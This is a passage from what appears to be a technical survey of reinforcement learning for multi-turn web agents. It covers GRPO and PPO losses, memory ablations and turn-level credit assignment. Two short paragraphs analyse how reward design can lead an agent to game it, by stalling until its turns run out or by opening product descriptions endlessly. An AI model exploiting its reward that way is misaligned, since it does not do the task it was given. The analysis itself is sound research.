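After old screenshots are deleted, the model relies on its past reasoning for what they showed, and that reasoning can be wrong. In one episode printed by Yang and colleagues, the task was to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The site listed dentists near Quincy, Washington, and the model reasoned that Quincy was in the 98011 area, although the dentist's address on the same page had a different zip code. The model answered at that point, but in a longer episode the mistake would have stayed in the history after the screenshot that contradicted it was deleted.

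### From one training example to ten

An episode mixes the model's writing with the website's, and only the model's part counts in the policy gradient. Training software applies this with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects the tokens to learn from. Leaving out clipping, the loss for an episode with advantage $A$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -A \sum_k m_k \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}),$$

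where $x_k$ is the $k$-th token, $x_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the task or the website. The model still reads the page when choosing its action, but the update does not train it to write the page. Without the mask, a successful purchase would make the model more likely to produce product listings. For a mathematics answer, the mask is simple: zeros for the question, then ones to the end.

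A model writes a mathematics answer by only adding tokens to the end, so the trainer can compute every token's probability by running the finished text through the model once. This also works for an agent that keeps its whole history, but it fails once the software starts deleting pages. If the model's input contains page 2 in full at turn 2 but only a placeholder for it at turn 3, no single text contains the right context for both responses.

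Yang and colleagues therefore make each turn a separate training example, which pairs the model's response with the exact history it saw at that turn. A ten-turn purchase becomes ten examples. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that this is accurate but wasteful, because the computer repeatedly processes the text that the histories share. Their system joins consecutive examples whenever one history exactly continues the previous one. In their runs with coding agents, an attempt still produced 2.4 examples on average.

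Splitting an attempt into several examples can distort GRPO's baseline, which is an average reward. Suppose one attempt succeeds and yields three examples, while another fails and yields one. The average reward is 0.5 per attempt but 0.75 per example, so how the software divides the text changes how far a success scores above the average. He and colleagues recommend averaging over attempts. GLM-5.2's developers moved from GRPO to PPO because attempts yielded uneven numbers of examples, but averaging over attempts corrects at least the baseline within GRPO.

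The trainer must also build each history exactly as the agent's software built it. Otherwise the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO compute for each token will be wrong. Before the first update, the ratio should be 1, because the current model is the one that wrote the episode. But if a token had a probability of 0.5 given the shortened history the agent acted on, and has a probability of 0.8 given the full history the trainer uses, the ratio starts at 1.6. OpenWebRL clips ratios at 1.28, so in a successful episode the token would contribute nothing to its update. In a failed episode, the update would lower the token's probability 1.6 times as strongly as it should.

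*Agent World Model* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, reports that many training frameworks process a finished episode in one pass with its full history, even if the deployed agent will see a shortened one. *RTPO* (2026) identifies the same mismatch as a cause of unstable training. The mismatch can also arise by accident. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the template that turns messages into tokens may drop earlier reasoning, so that the update trains the model on an episode that never took place. In a subtler case found by He and colleagues, a model wrote "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but the software later split the word into "hav" and "ing".

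None of this alters the policy gradient, which holds for whatever history the model had in view, and to that extent it supports the view that the single-turn algorithm transfers. But code written for single answers can safely treat an episode as one continuous text, whereas doing so for a web agent corrupts the update without producing an error message.

### Taking away one part of the memory

Yang and colleagues tested their scheme by changing one part at a time. They trained every variant from the same warm-started model with a 15-turn limit, so the variants should be compared with an agent trained under that limit rather than with their final agent.

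| What the model sees | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screenshot, past reasoning and feedback | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No textual feedback | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No past reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Removing past reasoning hurt performance most, lowering the Online-Mind2Web score by 23.7 points. The resulting agent did worse than the warm-started model had before any RL, both on Online-Mind2Web, where that model scored 47.0%, and on WebVoyager. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning serves as a compact memory of plans, past pages and failed attempts, and that without it the model has to plan from scratch at every turn.

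The drop probably overstates the value of this kind of memory, because the warm start had trained the model on histories that contained past reasoning, and it had learned to rely on them. A fairer test would also leave past reasoning out of the warm start. The results also don't clearly support the idea that memory matters most in long tasks. DeepShop had the longest episodes, averaging 14.2 turns when Yang and colleagues measured them with a larger model, but it had the smallest drop, at 8.6 points. WebVoyager had the shortest episodes, at 8.0 turns, and lost 14.6 points. DeepShop has only 150 tasks, though, so its drop could be due to chance.

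Removing the textual feedback lowered scores on the three benchmarks by 5.2, 8.0 and 6.6 points. Each drop is close to what chance could produce on a single benchmark, but scores fell on all three, so the effect is probably real. Adding a second screenshot made no consistent difference and increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. The agent could still see its past reasoning, so this result shows only that an extra screenshot adds little when the agent has already described the page in words.

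Studies of other agents find that keeping past reasoning has a much smaller effect. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that it adds about 2–5% on multi-turn tool calling. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning did not lower the average score on 80 agent tasks, 20 of them web tasks, and cut the text the model had to read by more than 60%. The most likely explanation is that such agents usually keep the results of their earlier actions, so the reasoning largely repeats what is already in the prompt. In OpenWebRL, by contrast, the reasoning is often the only record of what an earlier page showed.

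### Notes that the model cannot erase

In OpenWebRL, the model writes its reasoning to choose the next action, and this reasoning also happens to serve as memory. Yang and colleagues did not test notes written for later use. In *AgentFold* (2025), the agent writes summaries of its progress, keeping important findings separate and merging minor steps. *ECHO* (2026) reports that summaries make longer episodes possible, with the drawback that the agent also takes more turns and writes longer responses.

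Savadikar and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on websites. They used WebArena-Lite without its code-sharing site and varied only what the agent carried from one turn to the next. The first agent kept its past reasoning and actions, as in WebAgent-R1. The second kept a single memory that it rewrote every turn. The third, AMBER, added a note every turn and could not change or delete earlier ones. They trained all three with GRPO, with no separate reward for good notes.

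| What the 9-billion-parameter agent carries forward | Success, average of five runs | Prompt at turn 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 9,000 tokens |
| One memory, rewritten each turn | 32.8% | 4,000 tokens |
| Notes it can only add to | 36.9% | 7,400 tokens |
| Every page, with no training | 34.2% | 90,000 tokens |

Deliberate notes beat past reasoning by 8.5 points and used a shorter prompt. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the order was the same, but the gap was only 4.3 points.

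Rewriting fails when a new version of the memory omits a fact the agent still needs. In one task, the agent had to list the reviewers who praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. Two reviewers did, but their reviews never appeared on screen together. The rewriting agent recorded the first name, dropped it when it found the second, and gave an incomplete answer. It also forgot error messages, and in 15.4% of cases it repeated an invalid action six or more times, compared with 3.3% for AMBER. This is consistent with OpenWebRL performing worse without textual feedback.

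However, the rewriting agent's score rose to 35.6%, close to AMBER's, when Savadikar and colleagues gave it better examples of careful notes in its warm start. The main benefit of the append-only rule seems to be that the model doesn't have to learn, from a single reward at the end of the episode, to copy old facts forward.

In the last row of the table, an untrained model that could see every page did better than the trained agent that kept only its reasoning and actions, and came within three points of AMBER. Much of the improvement from RL on a shortened history may therefore come from making up for the information that was removed. Measuring how much would require training the same agent with every page in its prompt. Those 90,000-token prompts would fit in the context that Tai and colleagues used, but neither Savadikar and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran that experiment.

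## One reward for a whole episode

A ten-turn purchase ends with a single reward of 1 or 0, and multi-turn GRPO applies it to all ten responses. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The main drawback of sharing one result among all the turns is that it makes the updates noisy. Some papers from 2026 also call the method biased, meaning that its average update differs from the true policy gradient however many episodes it collects, but a small example shows that sharing the result does not cause such a bias.

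### The loss

The agent makes $G$ attempts at each task. Yang and colleagues write the loss that WebAgent-R1 introduced as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{|y_{i,t}|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y_{i,t}|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

$T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is the model's response at turn $t$, and $|y_{i,t}|$ is its length in tokens. The innermost sum averages over the tokens of one response, the middle one over the turns of one attempt, and the outer one over the group. The loss mask excludes the website's text from these sums.

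The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t,k}$ is the probability the current model gives to a token, divided by the probability the token had when the agent wrote it. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 if the trainer reuses the batch.

Clipping limits how far a token's probability drifts from its value when the agent wrote it. In a successful attempt, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$, and in a failed attempt, once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. OpenWebRL sets the two limits separately, at 1.28 and 0.8, which leaves more room for a token to become more likely than less likely. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping doesn't block updates to a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if a token from a failed attempt has become more likely since the agent wrote it, the update still lowers its probability.

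The advantage $A_i$ is computed with the same formula as for math problems, but using the episode's outcome reward instead of the score for an answer. The subscript $i$ refers only to the attempt, so every token in every turn of an attempt gets the same advantage. Apart from the extra sum over turns, this is the same as single-turn GRPO.

### Four attempts at a two-turn task

Suppose a shopping task takes two turns. The agent types a search query at the first and picks a product at the second, and each choice is good or bad with probability one half. A bad query returns no suitable product, so the agent succeeds only if both choices are good. Four attempts, one for each combination, give these values:

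| Query, product | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage | True advantage of the query | True advantage of the product choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Good, bad | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Bad, good | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bad, bad | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the second attempt, the agent searched well and then picked the wrong product. GRPO gives the query an advantage of −0.58, so this attempt wrongly makes a good query less likely. But the good query in the first attempt gets +1.73. Across the group, good queries average +0.58 and bad ones average −0.58, so training on all the attempts together teaches the agent to search well.

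The averages also have the right size. An agent that has typed a good query succeeds half the time, compared with a quarter of the time overall, a difference of 0.25. The average advantage for good queries is also +0.25 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

A real group of four would contain each combination exactly once only about 9% of the time. The other groups give lopsided updates, or no update if all four attempts fail, so the averages emerge only over many groups.

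The argument about bias begins at the second turn, because by then the attempts have reached different situations. After a good query, picking the right product raises the chance of success from one half to one. After a bad query, no product choice helps, so both choices have a true advantage of zero. The shared value is wrong in all four rows. It is +0.75 where the true advantage is +0.50, −0.25 where it is −0.50, and −0.25 in the two rows where it is zero.

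### Wrong about a turn, right on average

*RTPO* gives a general formula for these errors. Let $V(h_t)$ be the average final reward from history $h_t$, and $Q(h_t, a_t)$ the average once the agent has also taken action $a_t$. Then

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck after the turn}} + \underbrace{Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)}_{\text{true advantage}} + \underbrace{V(h_t) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{situation before the turn}}.$$

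The example ends after its second turn, so the first term is zero for that turn. The last term is +0.25 after a good query and −0.25 after a bad one, which accounts for every error in the product column.

*RTPO* calls this last term a bias and warns that it can reverse the update for a turn. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) similarly conclude that GRPO is exact for single-turn generation but has a bias that grows linearly with the stage of a multi-turn episode.

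Both papers are right that the shared value misjudges individual turns. But training uses the value only to weight a direction, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, so the errors bias the update only if they don't cancel when averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. After a bad query, they cancel because attempts that choose the good product lower the probability of choosing it, and attempts that choose the bad product lower the probability of choosing that one by the same amount.

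Equal probabilities are not necessary for this. Suppose the agent picks the good product 90% of the time even after a bad query. The update then pushes the good choice down nine times as often as the bad one, but each push is only a ninth as strong, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is smaller for a choice that the model already makes confidently. In general, for any number $b(h_t)$ that does not depend on the current action,

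$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t}\big[b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big] = b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{a_t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The supposed bias cancels because it does not depend on the current action. *RTPO* itself describes it as having no causal connection to that action. The formula in Mishra and colleagues contains the rewards collected before the current stage and the value of the current situation, both settled before the agent acts. Earlier in the same paper, they use the algebra above to show that subtracting a baseline of this kind adds no bias. The part of their formula that grows with the stage comes from intermediate rewards, which a web agent with a single outcome reward does not have. Their experiments trained a model on single-turn mathematics problems, so they do not test the multi-turn claim.

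Two other papers examine the same question and find no such bias. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for long conversations, and in *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate apps. Neither team was defending plain GRPO, since one prefers PPO and the other proposes its own way of giving turns separate credit. Ma and colleagues explain that a turn's reference value can come from turns with different histories, as long as the other attempts ran independently of the action in question.

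One small correction remains. The group's average includes the attempt's own reward, which does depend on its actions. Separating it out gives

$$R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big).$$

The average update is therefore the correct one multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 3/4 for a group of four and 15/16 for a group of sixteen. Its direction stays the same, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the smaller size.

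Independence between attempts matters more in practice. If attempts share an account, the actions in one can change the reward of another, and the baseline term no longer cancels exactly. Separate browsers and resettable sites guard against this and also help keep one attempt from altering the task for another.

### Where the noise comes from

The cancellation happens on average, but a web agent rarely sees exactly the same history twice, so a single update lowers the probability of choosing the good product without the matching decrease for the bad one. The reversals that *RTPO* describes therefore do occur in individual episodes, and they make the update noisy.

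Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, give an exact expression for the cost. At a given history, replacing the best possible baseline $b^*$ with another baseline $b$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\|^2 \,\big|\, h_t\big]\,(b - b^*)^2$$

to the variance of the update. The best baseline is usually close to $V(h_t)$, the agent's real chance of success from where it stands. After a good query in the example, that chance is 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5, the right product gets +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, and either result pushes the agent towards the right product by the same amount. With the shared baseline of 0.25, the values are +0.75 and −0.25. The average push is unchanged, but it is three times as strong when the agent happens to choose well.

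Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in an agent that answers questions by searching. They estimated $V(h_t)$ by grouping situations with identical observations. The gap between the real chance of success and the shared baseline could grow much larger as they raised the turn limit. Whether a search succeeds greatly changes the chance of a correct answer, so attempts at the same question soon have very different chances of success.

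They add that in extreme cases the shared baseline is worse than no baseline. This happens in the example after a bad query, when every reward is zero. With no baseline, the update would leave the product choice alone, whereas the shared baseline changes it in ways that later updates have to cancel. But over all the situations an agent reaches by a given turn, the average of $V(h_t)$ equals the overall success rate, so subtracting that rate gives a smaller average squared mismatch than subtracting nothing. The shared baseline can do more harm than good overall only if gradients are considerably larger in situations where the agent has no chance of success than in those where it is likely to succeed. This could happen, since improbable tokens produce large gradients, and Jiang and colleagues note that agents sample more of them after several rounds of tool feedback.

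If rewards are 0 or 1 and the overall success rate is $p$, the baseline's average squared error at any turn is at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25. This error is zero at the start, because every attempt begins in the same situation, and reaches $p(1-p)$ once the outcome is settled. An episode of 100 turns has more turns at which the baseline can be wrong than an episode of ten, but the same limit applies at each turn.

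PPO replaces the shared baseline with one learned by a second network, which helps only if that network predicts success well enough. Wang and colleagues show that the network's errors add variance in the same way as the shared baseline's mismatch. If the errors are larger than the mismatch, GRPO's simple average gives lower variance.

### When more turns mean more noise

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, argue that the noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. An episode's contribution to the policy gradient is

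$$\hat g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The variance of $\hat g$ is then about $T$ times the variance from one turn if the reward depends only weakly on any single action, the directions $u_t$ are uncorrelated across turns, and each turn contributes a similar amount. Under these conditions, a 30-turn episode gives about six times the variance of a 5-turn one.

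The directions are exactly uncorrelated if the data are on-policy, because $u_t$ averages to zero whatever happened before turn $t$. The other two conditions are less likely to hold on the web. The reward can depend strongly on a single action, as when a whole purchase depends on one query, and turns differ greatly in how much variance they contribute. For a choice between two options, with one parameter controlling the odds, the variance of $u_t$ is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the first option. This is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0099 when the model gives one option a probability of 99%. Twenty-five such near-certain choices add about as much variance as one even choice, so a long episode of mostly routine steps may have less variance than a short one full of hard choices.

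Wang and colleagues state more generally that noise grows with the number of turns if the average noise per turn does not shrink towards zero as episodes lengthen. The extra noise from the shared baseline also grows if the average mismatch per turn does not shrink. But the ratio of GRPO's noise to that of an ideal baseline can rise, stay level or fall, depending on which of these two averages changes faster, so the number of turns alone does not determine it.

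Longer tasks are also harder to complete, which affects the signal as well as the noise. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent that gets each required step right 95% of the time completes 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 46% of fifteen-step tasks. Lengthening the task in an experiment therefore changes the success rate along with the number of turns.

Their own experiment has this difficulty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only for a finished puzzle. They compared GRPO and PPO with evolution strategies. This method makes random changes to the model's parameters, runs whole episodes with each changed model, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. It never sums over actions, so it avoids this source of noise.

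The methods performed similarly on the two shorter puzzles. On the longest puzzle, evolution strategies led the better GRPO run by 12.5 percentage points, and the GRPO agent had come to use all 45 allowed turns. The difference fits the argument about variance, but it amounts to only four of the 32 test puzzles. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle with more empty cells also has more missing information, so the result does not isolate the effect of extra turns.

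Other results show that a shared advantage can work over many turns. Ma and colleagues trained plain GRPO as a comparison method on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps that an agent controls through tool calls, with up to 50 turns per attempt and only 90 training tasks. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Familiar apps, before RL | Familiar apps, after GRPO | Set including new apps, before RL | Set including new apps, after GRPO |
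|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 17.8% | 66.3% | 10.7% | 46.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 19.5% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 60.8% |
| 35 billion parameters | 37.3% | 75.0% | 27.8% | 66.7% |

These are large gains for a method that gives the same credit to useful and pointless actions. However, tool calls in a simulator are more reliable than clicks on live websites, so the simulator lacks some of the noise that a web agent faces. In the search experiments by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, GRPO was stable with a low turn limit but unstable with a higher one, while PPO stayed stable and learned more slowly. These results suggest that the number of turns predicts failure poorly unless one also knows how uncertain the agent is at each turn and how quickly its attempts diverge.

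### What more data will not correct

Collecting more episodes reduces noise, but it does not remove the effect of several other parts of GRPO, which change what the agent is learning to do.

Dividing by the standard deviation scales each task's update differently, because each task has its own standard deviation. For large groups, the division doubles the update for a task that the agent completes half the time and multiplies it by about 4.6 for a task that the agent completes 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat the division as a harmless change of scale that the learning rate can absorb, with a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. That is correct for a single task, but no single learning rate can absorb the different scales across tasks.

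If $p$ is the success rate on a task, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard task therefore counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on a moderate one. A developer may well want this emphasis on hard tasks. It isn't specific to multi-turn training, because single-turn GRPO weights mathematics problems in the same way.

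Clipping has no effect while all the token ratios are 1. When the trainer reuses a batch, clipping drops tokens whose ratios have moved far enough from 1, which changes the average update. Data from an older version of the agent also changes the average update, because clipped token ratios do not correct for how often the current agent would reach the pages in an old episode.

Asynchronous training makes this problem worse for long episodes than for short ones. *RTPO* describes how short episodes finish first and update the model while long ones are still running under the old version. The longest episodes are then the most out of date when they reach the trainer. These will often come from the tasks that need the most turns, so the distortion is greatest for tasks that are already difficult to learn.

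### Five turns against thirty

The factor $1/T_i$ in the loss also changes the objective, and here the two main web systems differ. WebAgent-R1 divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. OpenWebRL leaves the division out. For two attempts with advantages of the same size, the weights are:

| | Each turn of a 5-turn attempt | Each turn of a 30-turn attempt | Whole 5-turn attempt | Whole 30-turn attempt |
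|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent-R1 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenWebRL | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 |

Dividing by the number of turns probably carries over from single-turn GRPO, which averages over an answer's tokens so that a long answer does not outweigh a short one. The division gives every attempt the same total weight, so an agent that wanders until the turn limit cannot dominate the batch. Yang and colleagues object that it also reduces the weight of worthwhile long attempts. Each action in a task that takes 30 turns to complete gets a sixth of the weight of an action in a 5-turn task, and they argue that this weakens the signal from harder tasks.

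The policy gradient supports leaving the division out, since the original formula sums over all the actions in an episode. The effect of dividing is easiest to see by treating the baseline as a fixed number $b$ and ignoring clipping, the standard deviation and the averaging over tokens. The quantity $(R-b)/T$ is then just another score for a whole episode, so the update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\right]$$

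instead of $\mathbb{E}[R]$. With a baseline of 0.5, a success is worth +0.1 after 5 turns and about +0.017 after 30. A failure costs 0.1 after 5 turns and about 0.017 after 30. The agent gains by succeeding quickly, which most users would welcome. But if it is going to fail, it also gains by failing slowly. An agent that is stuck on a login page could learn to keep clicking until its turns run out.

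Leaving out the division removes this incentive but lets long attempts add more noise. If the directions at different turns are uncorrelated and similar in size, the size of their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of turns. Without the division, a 30-turn attempt then moves the model about 2.4 times as far as a 5-turn attempt with the same advantage. With the division, it moves the model only about 0.4 times as far, so neither rule makes long and short attempts move the model equally far.

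OpenWebRL's loss also departs from the policy gradient by averaging over the tokens within each turn. A 50-token response and a 500-token response get equal weight, so each token of the shorter one counts ten times as much. Ma and colleagues instead sum the loss over the whole batch and divide by the total number of generated tokens, so every token in the batch has the same weight before the advantage is applied. This is closest to the original formula, but it gives a turn with long reasoning more weight than a turn with a brief click.

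Omitting $1/T_i$ is better justified for an agent that must learn tasks of very different lengths, provided that the batches are large enough to absorb the extra noise. The scores of WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL don't show how much this matters in practice, because WebAgent-R1 reads HTML on five self-hosted sites, while OpenWebRL works from screenshots on the live web. Measuring the effect would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include $1/T_i$, with separate results for short and long tasks and a count of the turns used in failed attempts.

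## Assigning credit to individual turns

Multi-turn GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, which is correct on average but noisy. Turn-level credit instead gives turn $t$ of attempt $i$ its own advantage, $A_{i,t}$. The ideal value is $Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$, which is how much the agent's response changed its chance of success. Nobody can observe this change directly, so researchers estimate it from other attempts, a second network, or an outside measure of progress.

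### Redistributing the result or adding a reward

Some methods estimate each turn's contribution from final results alone, either by comparing the outcomes of different attempts or by training a network on those outcomes. The training objective is still to maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

Other methods bring in information that the final result does not contain, such as how much of the task is complete after turn 5. This can teach the agent something even if every attempt fails, but training then maximises

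$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R + \sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the extra reward at turn $t$. The policy that does best on this sum may not be the one that completes the most tasks. A shopping agent that earned 0.1 for every description it opened could do well by opening descriptions forever and buying nothing.

A common safeguard is to reward only changes in a measure of progress, $r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$. These rewards add up to $\Phi_T - \Phi_0$, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. If the measure ends at the same value in every episode, the sum is constant and adding these rewards doesn't change which policy is best. This result dates from 1999, and newer methods often meet only some of its conditions.

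### Comparing actions taken from the same page

GRPO's comparison is fair at the first turn because every attempt starts from the same page. GiGPO, short for group-in-group policy optimization, looks for later turns where it is also fair. It finds turns in different attempts that began in the same state and treats them as a small group of their own. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give the advantage as

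$$A_{i,t} = A_i^E + \omega A_{i,t}^S.$$

$A_i^E$ is the usual shared advantage, $A_{i,t}^S$ compares the turn with others from the same state, and $\omega$, normally 1, sets the balance between them. To compute $A_{i,t}^S$, GiGPO scores each turn by the discounted reward that followed it, $\sum_{u \ge t}\gamma^{u-t}r_{i,u}$, then subtracts the small group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.95 by default, makes later rewards count for less. If no other turn began in the same state, $A_{i,t}^S$ is zero and the turn keeps only the shared advantage.

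In two of the four attempts in the two-turn shopping example, the agent typed a good query and reached the same results page. It then picked the right product in one attempt and the wrong product in the other. The rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the second turns now receive +1 and −1. Both attempts with a bad query failed, so their product choices receive 0, which is their true advantage. But GiGPO then adds the shared value, so some of its noise remains. The totals are +2.73 and −1.58 after a good query and −0.58 for both choices after a bad one.

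GiGPO also gives the wrong credit to the good query in the failed attempt. It scores a turn by how that turn's attempt ended, so the query gets −0.58 from the comparison and another −0.58 from the shared term.

A trajectory graph corrects this by pooling everything that happened after each state. In GRAFT, a method that Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Back to the Definition*, each distinct state is a node and each action is an arrow to the next node. Attempts join wherever they reach the same state. A final node's value is the reward, and any other node's value is the average over the $n(s)$ recorded moves out of it:

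$$V(s) = \frac{1}{n(s)}\sum_{s \to s'} \gamma V(s'), \qquad A_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The software repeats the calculation on the left until the values converge, then credits each action with the change in value it caused. With $\gamma = 1$, the results page after a good query has a value of 0.5 and the search page has a value of 0.25, so each of the two good queries gets a credit of +0.25.

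| Query, product | Query, GiGPO comparison | Query, graph | Product, GiGPO comparison | Product, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | +1.73 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Good, bad | −0.58 | +0.25 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Bad, good | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, bad | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The graph recovers every true advantage here because the four attempts contain each combination exactly once, which real groups rarely do.

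On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRAFT reached a success rate of 82.3%, against 65.0% with GiGPO and 56.8% with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 82.8%, 72.8% and 66.1%. Yao and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

GRAFT rescales the advantages within each node by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Removing this step from a simplified version of GRAFT lowered success on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below GRPO's 72.8%. Following the textbook definition of an advantage was therefore not enough to beat shared credit on that game.

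### How often web pages match

WebShop's fixed search results and item pages suit these methods unusually well. On a live site, adverts, recommendations, pop-ups and stock levels change between visits, and two screenshots of the same page may never be identical. In *ProCAP*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that overlap between attempts can become sparse in open-ended environments. None of these papers measures this overlap on live websites.

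GRAFT can also merge states that are similar but not identical by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity threshold is hard to set for web pages because two views of a shoe may differ only in the selected colour, which decides whether the purchase succeeds.

Identical pages can represent different situations, as the sneaker's item page did before and after the agent read the description. If each node is a page, opening the description and going back returns the agent to the node where it started, so the total credit for the two moves is zero before discounting, even though reading the description was essential. Adding the agent's history to each node would fix this but make matches much rarer.

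If nothing matched after the first page, GiGPO would become multi-turn GRPO. A graph with no shared nodes would do worse, because every point on a path without branches has the same value, apart from discounting. The one-step formula would therefore put all the credit on the first turn and none on the rest.

GiGPO's results are consistent with this concern. It beat GRPO on WebShop and ALFWorld, where states recur, but *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found it slightly worse than GRPO for agents that search a large document collection, where different queries lead to different pages.

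### A learned forecast at each turn

PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come, so it can judge a page that no other attempt has visited. Most implementations make a prediction at every token, a habit from single-turn training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, instead make one prediction per turn, after the page has loaded and before the agent responds. They train the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the discounted reward that followed. They then compute

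$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

$\delta_t$ is the change in the forecast over one turn, plus any reward received. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much changes in later turns count towards the current turn.

$\lambda$ determines how much a bad forecast harms training. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the later forecasts cancel and leave $A_t = R - V(h_t)$. An error in the baseline $V(h_t)$ then adds noise but does not change the average update. With $\lambda = 0$, the forecast for the next page replaces the final result. Suppose the critic correctly values the search page at 0.25 but values the results page after a good query at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Each good query then gets an advantage of +0.05 instead of +0.25, and collecting more episodes does not correct this error unless the critic improves.

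Li and colleagues found $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ a good compromise. These values are practical only because they apply per turn rather than per token. A discount of 0.99 leaves 90% of the reward after ten turns, but less than a trillionth after 3,000 tokens. PPO with a forecast at every token failed unless both values were 1.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, forecast per token | PPO, forecast per turn |
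|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Training collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Training collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The forecast per turn clearly improved average reward on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. On WebShop it added only 0.01 to 0.03, and some of that gain may come from Turn-PPO clipping whole responses instead of single tokens. If each token in a 300-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the response becomes 35% more likely, which is past the clipping limit of 20%. The two versions of PPO therefore differ in how cautiously they update as well as in how they assign credit.

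The comparison with GRPO has a similar problem. In the WebShop runs, each PPO batch contained one attempt at each of 256 tasks, while GRPO needed 16 attempts per task and so covered only 16 tasks. A prompt that Li and colleagues reproduce also included instructions to buy within ten actions and never open a description, which removes much of the information-gathering that makes web tasks hard.

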